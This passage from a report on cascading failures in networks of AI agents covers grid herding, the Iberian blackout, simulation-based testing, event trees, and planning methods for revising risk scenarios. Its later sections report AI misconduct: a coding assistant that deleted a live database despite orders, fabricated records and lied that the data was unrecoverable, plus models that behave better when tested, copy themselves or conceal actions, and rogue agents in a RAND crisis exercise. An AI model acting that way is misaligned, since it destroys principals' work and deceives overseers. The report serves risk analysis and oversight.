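The dip would be worse if the reserve were already partly in use. Europe's frequency often dips around 22:00 because power stations change their output together when one trading period ends and the next begins. The largest recent dips were about 0.125 hertz, according to the SO ESC minutes. If the reserve responds in proportion to the dip and is fully used at 0.2 hertz, a dip of that size uses more than 60 percent of it. Battery agents would plausibly switch at the same moment, since that is when new prices begin. Even without AI, the existing dips are a mild form of herding on a shared clock.

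In the scenario, virtual power plants trade electricity and also sell reserve capacity, and both could rely on the same batteries. If a low price makes those batteries charge together, the charging creates the disturbance and may also use up the capacity that should correct it. Operators could protect the reserved capacity by keeping it out of trading.

If the reserves weren't enough, automatic equipment would disconnect some customers to restore the balance. ENTSO-E's *System Defence Plan* (2022) analyses imbalances of up to 10 percent of total demand, or as much as 44,000 MW. An imbalance that large would take 8.8 million of the batteries. A herd could black out the continent through a shortage of power alone only if the automatic disconnections failed and the herd was either enormous or acted when reserves were low.

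All this assumes that the batteries are spread widely. If most of them are in one region, they could disturb the local voltage long before the continent runs short of power.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Voltage problems caused the blackout that hit continental Spain and Portugal in 2025. ENTSO-E (2026) attributes it to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid drops in output and generator disconnections. None of these factors involves an AI agent, but the blackout can still serve as a check on the last part of the scenario, in which a local disturbance brings down a whole grid.

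Frequency is nearly the same throughout a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) describes how the voltage in Spain rose until generators disconnected automatically. Some of these generators had been holding the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power flow that supports voltage but does no useful work. Without them, the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Lines also push the voltage up when they carry less power, so this cascade was almost the reverse of an overload.

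| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | First significant variations in voltage |
| 12:32:57 | Loss of 355 MW in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Loss of 727 MW in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Loss of 928 MW across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal drop out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

The three losses add up to 2,010 MW. Power Peak Digest, drawing on the panel's earlier factual report, puts the sudden losses at more than 2,500 MW. Both figures are below the 3,000 MW that reserves should cover, so a grid can collapse even when its reserves should be sufficient. Automatic disconnection of customers started, but it couldn't stop a cascade caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers corrects a shortage of power, but it also leaves the lines more lightly loaded. The battery calculation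 is incomplete because it deals only with the balance of supply and demand.

The failure happened so fast that people could do almost nothing to stop it. Staff had to manually connect the coils that lower the voltage. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of the coils' capacity was in use, and there was no time to connect the rest. Earlier that day, operators had damped the oscillations, but the measures they used also raised the voltage. Digital Substation reports that the grid had passed its standard security calculations that morning, which test whether it can survive the loss of any single component. The test is sensible, but it doesn't cover dozens of generators disconnecting because of one another.

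Two of the findings matter for agents in homes. Small generators, including household solar panels, also disconnected as the voltage rose. ENTSO-E found that some generators with no limit on how fast they could change their output did so almost instantly, which caused fast changes in voltage. Thousands of home agents that follow the same price could have a similar effect, even if their combined change in power is modest for the continent.

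The cross-border links had mixed effects. Portugal had no disconnections until 12:33:18, then collapsed with Spain. But once the lines to France had disconnected, the failure spread no further, apart from a brief disturbance in a small area of southern France.

The blackout supports the claim that a local disturbance can spread through a national grid within seconds, but it provides no evidence for the herding, collusion or private languages that come earlier in the scenario.

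### Seventeen risks and a slower kind of harm

Darius and colleagues sort 17 risks into seven groups. They drew the risks from the grid scenario, a second scenario on social welfare, earlier research and a few smaller examples.

| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Agents exchange too little, or in ways that people can't follow | Private languages in the grid |
| Start-up | An early mistake persists | A false "high-risk" label |
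| Limit | Agents settle into a harmful shared habit | Herding |
| Exit | Agents leave, and the system suffers | Citizens' agents stop dealing with an agency |
| Coalition-building | Some agents gain at the expense of the rest | Tacit collusion |
| Resource management | Agents overuse a shared resource or divide it unfairly | Extra checks on poor districts |
| Complexification | Simple problems combine into a larger one | Markets that lurch between bubbles and crashes |

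The groups overlap, so they are more useful as a checklist than as a strict classification. "Start-up" and "limit" describe when a problem appears, while most of the others describe how it works. Tacit collusion, for example, could equally be a limit risk.

In the welfare scenario, an agency's agent wrongly labels a citizen as high-risk, and other agencies' agents treat the label as fact. Whole groups of people then face more checks and get less help, although nothing breaks down. An analyst who looks only for sudden failures would miss this harm.

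### How much the scenario adds

The herding loop is the study's best result because it runs through parts with different owners. A trading company can test its agent and a news site can check its articles without either finding a fault. A battery that charges when electricity is cheap is also working as intended. Whether it does harm depends on how many other batteries charge at the same time and where they are, which testing a single battery can't measure.

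Many of the scenario's agents don't yet exist in the roles it gives them. Automated trading already exists, so herding and collusion are the patterns closest to current practice. But Darius and colleagues describe national control rooms in which human operators use advanced software, and they assume the AI agents that allocate reserves or relieve overloaded lines. They also assume the specialised cross-border agents and a home in which every appliance is an agent. Grid agents with a private language are still a subject of research, so the seven-stage cascade is the most speculative part of the scenario.

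The study gives no probabilities and doesn't estimate how many agents would react to the same signal, how much equipment they would control in one region, or how quickly operators would respond. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether agents reacting together would cause an afternoon of high market prices or a blackout.

Darius and colleagues leave prevention to later research, but the battery example suggests one inexpensive measure. If each battery waited a random time of up to ten minutes before responding to a new price, demand would rise by about 5 MW per second instead of jumping by 3,000 MW. Slower reserves would then have time to act, and the price could recover before all the batteries had switched. The delay would help less if the batteries were all in one district, where even a gradual rise could overload the local lines.

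## Testing scenarios and estimating likelihood

An analyst can use a simulation to partly check whether a random delay would stop home batteries from disturbing the grid. The simulation shows what follows from stated assumptions. Other steps in a scenario need tests on real agents, to show whether they behave as assumed, or exercises, to show whether people would respond in time. An estimate of likelihood has to combine this evidence with judgement.

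### Simulation with simple agents

The test that takes the least computing replaces each agent with a short rule, such as "charge when the price falls below 5 cents". A computer can simulate hundreds of thousands of these agents many times, with and without the delay. This shows whether herding can grow under the rule, but not whether real trading agents follow the rule.

Analysts can narrow this gap by measuring how real agents respond. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, studied networks of 1,000 language-model agents. Each agent decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had shared it. For each post, and each combination of the number of accounts followed and the number that had shared it, they queried the model 200 times and recorded how often it chose to share. They then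 replaced the model with random draws at the measured rates. The resulting cascades closely matched those of the full simulation, including how many initial sharers a post needed to take over the network.

The prediction worked only if the rule included the number of contacts. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1 percent of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it did so 20 to 94 percent of the time, depending on the post. A rule based only on the proportion of contacts treats these cases as identical, and it mispredicted the cascades. Similarly, a dispatcher's reaction to one robot out of four may not reliably predict its reaction to five out of twenty.

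These agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the close match is unsurprising. Agents that remember weeks of conversation would need far more measurements.

### Simulation with language-model agents

Analysts can also put the real agents into a simulated environment. Reid and colleagues (2025) call simulation "the workhorse of pre-deployment testing" because an agent's behaviour depends on what has happened to it before, which isolated questions can't reproduce. Simulation can reveal failures that nobody specified in a rule, such as a robot rewording "closed" as "collapsed".

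Realistic conversations between agents can make a simulation look more accurate than it is. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) cites a review in which 22 of 35 studies relied mainly on "believability" to validate their simulations.

Results can also depend on seemingly trivial details. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate with or betray the other. Changing only the layout of an agent's character description shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by as much as 76 percentage points, but another model's by only 1 point. Ye and colleagues argue that claims need more checking the stronger they are. One simulation may be enough to suggest a path that a failure could take, but a claim that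 some safeguard would block that path should hold across different wordings and models.

Agents that interact are also not independent samples. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026), groups of eight copies of a model discussed a budget for 30 rounds. The discussion changed how the agents answered an unrelated personality questionnaire. Agents that wrote alone for as long also changed, though somewhat less. Zheng and colleagues conclude that each group counts as one observation.

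Counting each agent, rather than each simulation run, as an independent trial can make failures seem much less likely than the evidence supports. Suppose ten simulations with 100 agents each end without a cascade. An analyst who counts 1,000 independent successes would conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that failures occur less than about 0.3 percent of the time. But only the ten runs are independent, and at the same confidence level they are compatible with a cascade in up to 26 percent of runs.

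### Harmless tracers and attacks on a live platform

Testers can release a harmless tracer in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the network, and follow it. Xie and colleagues planted a random codeword as their tracer. The hospital could use an invented parcel number. If the number appeared in the building agent's notes, the analysts would have found a link missing from their map.

Testers can also introduce faults deliberately. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that this lets engineers control and repeat the conditions of a failure. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can delay a message between two agents. The tool marks the delay in the log where the message would normally appear, so testers can compare the disturbed run with an ordinary one step by step.

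A fault can reach an agent without changing what the agent does. *SSCBench* (2026) therefore measures separately whether a fault spreads and whether an agent still relies on it after seeing contrary evidence. In the hospital, testers could plant a false report that the footbridge is closed, show the dispatcher that another robot has just crossed it, and see which route the dispatcher chooses.

Tracers show where content can spread better than they show how often harmful content would spread there. They may overstate the danger, since Papadopoulos and colleagues found that benign ideas spread more readily than harmful ones, or understate it, because a simple tracer lacks the disguise and forwarding instructions that harmful content may have.

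A live test platform has conditions that a new sandbox lacks. On the platform that Microsoft Research attacked, agents had to wait 30 minutes between posts and lost access to some tools if their reputation fell too low. A successful attack under these conditions is good evidence that the attack path exists, but not of how often such attacks would happen. Earlier tests also made some agents more cautious before later attacks were tried.

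Testers should check that the test environment is isolated before they start. Otherwise a test can reach real companies, as security tests did in 2026.

### From a hundred agents to millions

Results from the six agents that passed on Microsoft's message, or even from all of the platform's hundred or so agents, may not hold for millions of agents.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studied a game in which pairs of agents score points for choosing the same word. The researchers measured how four language models responded, then used those responses to simulate groups of many sizes. In one case, groups of six or more tended to settle on the opposite word from the one individual agents preferred. In another, chance still affected the result in groups of up to about 10,000. Above a certain size, which varied with the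 model and the words, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word.

A test with five agents could mislead us about how a larger network would behave, and a test with a hundred could look random even though the result for a million would be predictable. Predictable results aren't necessarily safe, since a large network might reach the same bad outcome every time.

Studies disagree about whether large groups follow a majority more readily than small ones. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) compared groups of 20 to 500 agents and found that the larger ones were probably at least as prone to harmful agreement as groups of 50. De Marzo and colleagues had found that the pull of the majority weakens as groups grow, and that beyond a critical size they no longer reach consensus. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this limit to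 the difficulty of judging a majority's size from a long list of opinions. If so, software that showed agents a count might remove the limit, so a scenario shouldn't treat it as a natural safeguard.

Analysts can repeat a test with, for example, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents to see whether the result still changes as the number of agents grows. *WolfSociety* (2026), a study of harmful agents in a simulated financial market, points to finite-size scaling, a more formal version of this method from physics. Finite-size scaling helps distinguish a real tipping point from an effect of testing too few agents.

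Small tests also miss rare events. If each agent has a one-in-a-million chance per day of starting a cascade, a hundred agents would start one about every 27 years, while five million would start five a day.

Each of Flint's simulated groups ran on a single model, but millions of agents on the internet would have different models, owners and limits. Reid and colleagues (2026) expect failures in open environments to appear at the scale of whole populations, and they list the evaluation of multi-agent systems as a gap in current methods. Evidence that a mechanism exists, such as agents forwarding a message, seems more likely to hold in these larger populations than estimates of how often it happens.

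### Four stages of testing

No single test is enough, so Reid and colleagues proposed in 2025 that organisations test in stages, each exposing people to slightly more risk than the last. The hospital examples in the table were added for this report.

| Stage | What it involves | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation and probing | Simplified situations | Agents respond to invented closure reports |
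| Sandboxed testing | Realistic conditions in full isolation | The complete software directs simulated robots |
| Pilot programme | Limited real use with extra supervision | Two robots carry non-urgent parcels |
| Full deployment with monitoring | Checks for known failures and ways to discover unknown ones | The whole fleet works, and staff can report odd behaviour |

If a result contradicts one from an earlier stage, the organisation should find out why before continuing. A successful pilot can also be misleading, because its extra supervisors may solve coordination problems that would go unnoticed in normal use.

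One of the report's examples is a factory where a forecasting agent misreads a sales figure and other agents order materials, overtime and transport to match. Testers introduce the error in a sandbox and add up the unnecessary spending. They also time how long a human manager takes to trace the problem. For a cascade, the tracing time may be the more useful result because it shows how far a failure could spread before anyone knew where to stop it.

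Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor to estimate the rate in real use. If a failure occurs in 2 percent of simulated runs and the analyst chooses a factor of 5, the estimate is 10 percent. Less realistic simulations should have larger factors, but choosing the factor is still a matter of judgement. The method fails when a simulation produces no failures, because the estimate is then zero whatever the factor. For rare failures, Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately putting the system under stress rather than repeating normal runs.

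### RAND's robot crisis

Testing agents doesn't show whether officials could handle a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with a different group each time. The 50 participants included 17 current or former US government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted entirely of officials, while another had only one official.

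The participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. In the first turn, they learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks worldwide. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through systems around the world, and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

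In the first turn, the recommendations depended on whom participants blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

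Participants also found steps that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups wanted international cooperation, including with China. Two groups discussed the public's role but did not agree. Some participants thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that this would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

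The exercise exposed several gaps:

- **Attribution:** Officials had no quick way to find out who or what was behind the attack.
- **Targeted shutdown:** They couldn't switch off only the dangerous machines. They would need to know which machines were in use, get help from manufacturers, some of them abroad, and possibly have physical switches built in.
- **Communications:** One group pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the networks that officials would need to coordinate a response.
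- **Backups:** All four groups wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure.
- **Planning:** Nobody had prepared a detailed plan for such an attack.

An exercise like this tests the response to an event and gives no evidence that the event is likely. Smith and colleagues wrote the attack into the story, and they emphasised loss of control because its potential harm is often described as very large. The design also influenced the results. Participants naturally asked who was responsible, because the story at first left that out. They got a clear answer a week later, which might not happen in a real crisis.

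Smith and colleagues may give future participants a way to identify the attacker quickly. Participants wanted this ability, but comparing those runs with the first four would be more informative because it would show whether the ability changes decisions. A hospital can run a much smaller exercise by calling the cleaning contractor's duty manager at 2 a.m. and measuring how long it takes to get a machine moved.

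### An event tree with invented numbers

An event tree follows a seed past each barrier that could stop it. Multiplying the number of seeds by each barrier's chance of failing gives the expected number of harmful events. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the hospital's dispatcher receives 12 false closure reports a year. It believes a false report 10 percent of the time. A checking agent then misses the mistake 20 percent of the time, and the supervisor misses 25 percent of the mistakes that remain. If each mistake that gets through jams the lift lobby, the expected number of jams per year is

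12 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.06,

or about one every 17 years.

Now suppose the checking agent runs on the same model as the dispatcher, and this model also writes the summary on the supervisor's screen. A report that fools the dispatcher is then more likely to get past the other two. If their chances of missing it rise to 0.6 and 0.7, the result is

12 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.504,

or about one jam every two years.

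| False reports per year | Independent barriers | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 12 | 12 |
| Believed by the dispatcher | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Also missed by the checking agent | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Also missed by the supervisor | 0.06 | 0.50 |

The assumption about dependence affects the result far more than the precision of any single number. If the dispatcher accepted 12 percent of false reports instead of 10 percent, the first result would rise only from 0.06 to 0.072. If the supervisor never detected anything, the first result would be 0.24, still less than half the result with the shared weakness.

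Testing each barrier separately wouldn't reveal that they tend to fail on the same reports. If the checking agent misses 60 percent of the reports that fool the dispatcher and about 16 percent of the others, it misses 20 percent overall, the same rate as a checker that misses 20 percent of both groups.

It could do this by planting false reports in a sandbox and checking whether each one gets past all three barriers. Out of 100 reports, an average of about four would get through with the shared weakness, but usually none or one without it. The supervisor shouldn't know which reports are planted, and each report needs a fresh run so that earlier ones don't influence the agents.

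An event tree works best when a failure meets barriers one after another. It is less suited to a loop such as herding, where the result of one step changes the probabilities at an earlier step.

### The dispute over numbers

Critics call such estimates false precision, because a figure like 0.06 looks like a measurement even when every number behind it is a guess. This objection is strongest for events that have never happened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for estimating the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, so each estimate rests on subjective judgement. In a large survey of AI researchers, estimates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that estimates may differ because people have different circumstances in mind, such as different safeguards.

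Agreement doesn't make such estimates reliable either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered the survey's question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers were between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. But language models share many errors, so their agreement may only reflect similar training data.

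Defenders of numerical estimates answer that people already rely on unstated probabilities when they make decisions. A hospital that spends nothing on preventing jams is acting as if they were too rare or too harmless to justify the expense. If the hospital writes down a probability, others can challenge the estimate and later compare it with what happened.

A rough estimate may also be enough for a decision. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how high a probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. The hospital can similarly calculate how many jams a year would justify buying a safeguard. Suppose a jam costs 100,000 euros and a safeguard that prevents all jams costs 20,000 euros a year. The safeguard is worth buying if the hospital would otherwise have more than 0.2 jams a year. The estimate of 0.06 is well below this threshold,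 while the estimate of 0.5 is well above it. The hospital therefore needs to know whether its barriers share a weakness, but not whether the dispatcher believes 10 or 12 percent of false reports.

The defenders' case is stronger for the hospital, which can count false reports and test its barriers, but the critics' case is stronger for network-wide loss of control, because nobody can count the events that could start it or test every organisation's barriers. A single probability for that outcome would hide more than it explained. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, researchers can still ask which assumptions matter most, what evidence would change the assessment, and which safeguards would work under a wide range of conditions.

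## Revising scenarios as evidence arrives

The hospital's estimate of 0.06 jams a year holds only while its three barriers are independent. If a supplier's overnight update switches the checking agent to the dispatcher's model, the estimate may need to rise to about 0.5, even though the hospital has changed nothing. A scenario written the day before would still seem convincing, although its estimate might now be far too low.

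Several ordinary changes can have this effect. A new model may accept reports that the old one would have checked. A wider permission may let an agent cancel orders that it could previously only read. Sharing a folder with another department creates a new link. Since these changes can happen within weeks, a scenario that analysts review once a year may be wrong for most of that year. Some events should therefore prompt an immediate revision.

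| Event | Example in the hospital | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| New shared model | One model now runs the dispatcher and the checking agent | Whether the barriers still fail independently |
| New link across organisations | The cleaning contractor's agent starts booking the lift | The paths, and who can stop each step |
| New permission | The dispatcher can now cancel medicine orders | How bad the end state could be |
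| Incident | Robots block an emergency team | Every step, including the limits that failed |
| Near miss | A porter happens to clear the lobby in time | What would have happened without the porter |
| Failed test | A planted closure report passes all three barriers | The estimated failure rates |

Near misses can show which version of a scenario is true, though they are easy to overlook because nobody gets hurt. The supervisor would catch three out of four mistakes if the barriers were independent, but fewer than half if they shared the weakness.

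### Finding the assumptions that matter

Most methods for keeping plans up to date start from the plan's assumptions. RAND developed one of them, assumption-based planning, for US Army planners who were looking up to 30 years ahead. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

1. List the important assumptions, meaning those whose failure would significantly change the plan.
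2. Mark the ones that a plausible event could break within the planning period.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show an assumption becoming more or less secure.
4. Define shaping actions, which usually help an assumption to hold.
5. Define hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

In a later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the last two steps using the example of a dinner date. Having an unreliable car repaired beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's car is a hedging action. The hospital's scenario might assume that the contractor's duty manager answers the phone at night. A contract requiring an answer within five minutes would be a shaping action, and teaching porters to move the cleaning machines would be a hedging action.

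Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to find. For the Army, Dewar and colleagues asked military and RAND experts to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing the Army's new role. The questions showed which changes the experts thought would matter. A nurse, an engineer and a porter could imagine returning to the hospital after a year away and ask similar questions, such as whether the robots still have the lift to themselves at night.

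If the list of assumptions gets too long, Dewar and colleagues suggest keeping those with the highest risk, roughly importance multiplied by the probability of failure. But they advise against cutting early. The disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe, for example, once looked unlikely enough to leave out.

A good signpost has to be unambiguous and genuine. In one of the Army's scenarios, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. Even UN intervention in each of the next seven conflicts would not have settled whether that was happening, so planners had to judge how much supporting and contrary evidence would be enough. Ensuring that a signpost is genuine is a particular problem with AI agents. Some models behave better when they recognise a test, so a signpost based only on test results may be falsely reassuring.

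### Deciding before a plan stops working

A signpost is of little use if it appears too late to act on. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, deal with this by estimating how long each measure will remain good enough. Their method has eight steps before the plan goes into operation:

1. Describe the system, the main uncertainties and what would count as success.
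2. Compare present and possible future conditions with that definition to find gaps.
3. List actions that could close the gaps.
4. Estimate when each action would stop being good enough, and drop the ineffective ones.
5. Join actions into pathways, so that a new one takes over when the last one fails.
6. Choose a few preferred pathways.
7. Add corrective actions, and the trigger values that would start them.
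8. Write a plan that says what to do now, what to postpone and what to monitor.

An action reaches its "adaptation tipping point" when it no longer meets the plan's objectives. Its "sell-by date" is when it is expected to reach that point, which differs between scenarios. In an illustrative study of the Rhine delta, Haasnoot and colleagues estimated that the existing water plan would suffice for about 30 years and that improvements would add about 10 more.

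The decision to change course has to come before the tipping point, because a new measure takes time to prepare. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, subtract this lead time from the date of the tipping point to find when to decide. Suppose the hospital's porters could carry 30 urgent deliveries an hour if the robots stopped. Demand is now 18 an hour and grows by 2 each month, so it will reach 30 in six months. If hiring and training more porters takes four months, the hospital must decide within two months. Demand will then be 22 an hour, which is the threshold for action.

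If demand instead grew by 4 a month, it would reach 30 in three months, and the hospital would already be too late. The analysts should therefore monitor the growth rate of demand as well as its level.

Haasnoot and colleagues also distinguish signposts that track outside conditions from signposts that track performance. Growth in the number of robots, an outside condition, can give an earlier and clearer signal than the number of jams, which many other things affect. But jams are more likely to convince a manager to spend money, so it makes sense to track both.

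The method suits slow changes such as sea-level rise, where planners may have decades to monitor conditions before acting. But a supplier can replace a model overnight, so the hospital needs hedging actions ready before such changes happen, such as a way to switch back to the old model.

### An indicator, a threshold, an owner and a date

These methods fit into a simple table with a row for each important assumption. The entries below are invented.

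| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The checking agent catches what fools the dispatcher | Share of such planted reports that it misses | 30 percent | Safety engineer | 15 January, or after any model update |
| Porters could replace the robots | Urgent deliveries per hour | 22 | Head porter | 1 February |
| Only two agents give the robots orders | Other senders in the robots' logs | One | Network administrator | 8 January |
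| The contractor can clear the lift quickly | Response time in a night drill | 10 minutes | Night supervisor | 1 March |

Ownership of monitoring is easy to neglect. *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* frames this as a question of who should monitor what, when and for whom. An owner who can see a problem but can't act on it needs direct contact with someone who can. The hospital can't detect a supplier's model update on its own, so its contract should require the supplier to give notice.

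Haasnoot and colleagues judge signposts by whether they are measurable, timely, reliable, convincing to decision-makers, and connected to an institution that can act. Each indicator needs to be more reliable as the table grows. With 20 indicators that each give a false alarm in 5 percent of months, the hospital would get at least one false alarm in about 64 percent of months. The hospital should therefore investigate weak signals further and make a new plan only when a signal is strong.

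### Indicators of loss of control

Some indicators concern the behaviour of the agents themselves. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a February paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, adapt a warning method that intelligence services used in the Cold War to watch for military attacks. They use "indicator" for a behaviour to watch for and "indication" for evidence that it has occurred. Their seven indicators include these five:

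| Indicator | Meaning | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply | Missing reasoning records or invented justifications |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | Different answers in tests and in real use |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access beyond what people allowed | Unusual permission requests or network connections |
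| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Meeting a target by harmful means in a new setting |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less truthful or safe | Unlogged changes to the model |

The other two are manipulation, especially of vulnerable people, and self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown.

The paper also proposes warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for an emergency in which corrective measures no longer work. The levels are hard to use as thresholds because the paper doesn't define words such as "sporadic" and "widespread" numerically. In one of its cases, from 2025, a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite orders to change nothing. It then made up more than 4,000 user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see three indicators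 in this case. The description of level 4 includes three indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm, all of which seem to fit. But it also includes widespread incidents, and this one was isolated and soon contained. Careful readers could therefore assign different levels, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues don't say which level applies now.

The scheme has a larger gap for cascades, because it includes cascading effects across connected systems only at level 5, when there is little left to contain. Its indicators mostly describe how a single AI system behaves, and the stopped taxis in Wuhan would probably have triggered none of them. Network operators also need indicators for the links between systems, such as the number of links that cross organisations, the length of the queue for human help, and the number of agents repeating an unconfirmed claim.

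### What one test adds

When an indicator changes, analysts have to decide how far to change their beliefs. Suppose they think there is a 0.2 probability that the hospital's network amplifies errors. They release a harmless tracer and it spreads widely, which would happen in 80 percent of tests if the network amplifies errors and in 10 percent if it doesn't.

To see what this means, imagine 100 such networks. Twenty amplify errors, and the tracer spreads widely in 16 of them. The other 80 don't, but the tracer still spreads widely in 8. So 16 of the 24 wide spreads occur in networks that amplify errors, and the probability rises to two thirds:

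(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 = 2/3.

The odds are now 2 to 1 in favor of the network amplifying errors. If it does, a second tracer in an independent test is eight times as likely to spread widely, so a wide spread would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If the second tracer didn't spread widely, the probability would fall to 31 percent, still higher than at the start.

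A second test adds less evidence if its result shares a cause with the first. The tracer may have spread because it looked like an urgent medicine order. If so, it would probably spread again from the same starting point in any network. Suppose that, after one wide spread, the tracer spreads widely again 90 percent of the time in a network that amplifies errors and 70 percent of the time in one that doesn't. A second wide spread then raises the probability that the network amplifies errors only from 67 to 72 percent. If the tracer was certain to spread widely again in both kinds of network, the repeat adds nothing.

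Testers can make the second test more informative by clearing the agents' memories and changing both the tracer and the agent that receives it first. They also need to report every test, because even in a network that doesn't amplify errors, there is a 65 percent chance that a tracer will spread widely in at least one of ten independent tests. A colleague who hears only that "a tracer spread widely" during those ten tests should raise the probability that the network amplifies errors from 20 percent to just 28 percent.

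The result also depends on the 10 percent figure, which is easy to get wrong. If tracers spread widely in 40 percent of networks that don't amplify errors, the first test would raise the probability only to one third. If the hospital later replaces the dispatcher's model, the analysts should test again because the network has changed. They needn't return all the way to 0.2, since the links are the same.

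### Two scenarios after their time

Old scenarios offer a different kind of evidence, because people can compare their assumptions with what happened. Joelle Jenny contributed a short scenario called "A Tangled Web" to the 2018 *Global Risks Report* and explained its reasoning in the World Economic Forum's *AI weeds*. Developers would give useful programs more autonomy, then the ability to hide from antivirus software, copy themselves, move between systems and change their own code. Even if no one intended harm, the copies would vary and evolve like weeds, slowly filling the internet's memory and bandwidth.

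*Automation, Autonomy & Megacities 2025* (Bochman and Assante, 2017) is a fictional review of the year 2025, written for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre. In Bangkok, hackers disable the water pumps. In Shanghai, a faulty software update leaves trackside sensors in sleep mode for too long, and safety rules stop the trains. Stranded passengers overload the taxi apps and phone networks, and the phone network overload causes local power cuts. Hackers stop lifts across Mexico City, and a foreign state blacks out New York for weeks.

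| Assumption | What has happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Programs gain autonomy across many fields | Largely right |
| Developers let programs hide and copy themselves for convenience | Mostly wrong, though some models copied themselves or concealed their actions in tests without being designed to |
| Self-copying programs choke the internet | Nothing similar has happened |
| Cyberattacks cripple three huge cities in 2025 | None of the three attacks happened |
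| A software fault and a safety rule stop a city's transport | Not in Shanghai, but driverless taxis in Wuhan probably stopped under a similar rule |
| One failed service overloads others | Right, for example in San Francisco |

"A Tangled Web" also left out the limits people would set. Microsoft's circulating message used up computing power much as a weed would, but it stopped when the agents reached their action limits.

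Bochman and Assante called their crises "very plausible – and actually quite likely", and thought much of what they described would probably happen by 2025 unless people changed course. This was wrong as a forecast of four disasters in one year. One year without the attacks doesn't show that they are impossible, though, and a warning can lead people to prevent what it describes. The Shanghai story has held up best. It needs no attacker, and its separate steps resemble events that later happened elsewhere.

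That comparison is generous, because "one failure overloads another" is vague enough to match something in almost any year. The authors could have made the test stricter by stating in 2017 which observations would count against each step. For example, they assumed that emergency services' only backup for a mobile phone network would be another mobile phone network, which anyone could have checked every year.

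### Hazards that appear after the design stage

Harel's main criticism of STPA, which applies to both scenarios, is that designers can't identify every hazard in advance when AI components change their behaviour and circumstances keep changing. Harel argues that the system should therefore check its own assumptions while it runs. All its parts would share a description of the current situation, which would determine what each part may do. If the parts arrived at different descriptions, or no description fitted the situation, the system would switch to a safe mode that allowed only cautious actions.

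The claim about design is correct, and Dewar says much the same about plans. Running checks would also detect the conflict between the building agent and the dispatcher in the lift lobby, even if nobody had foreseen it.

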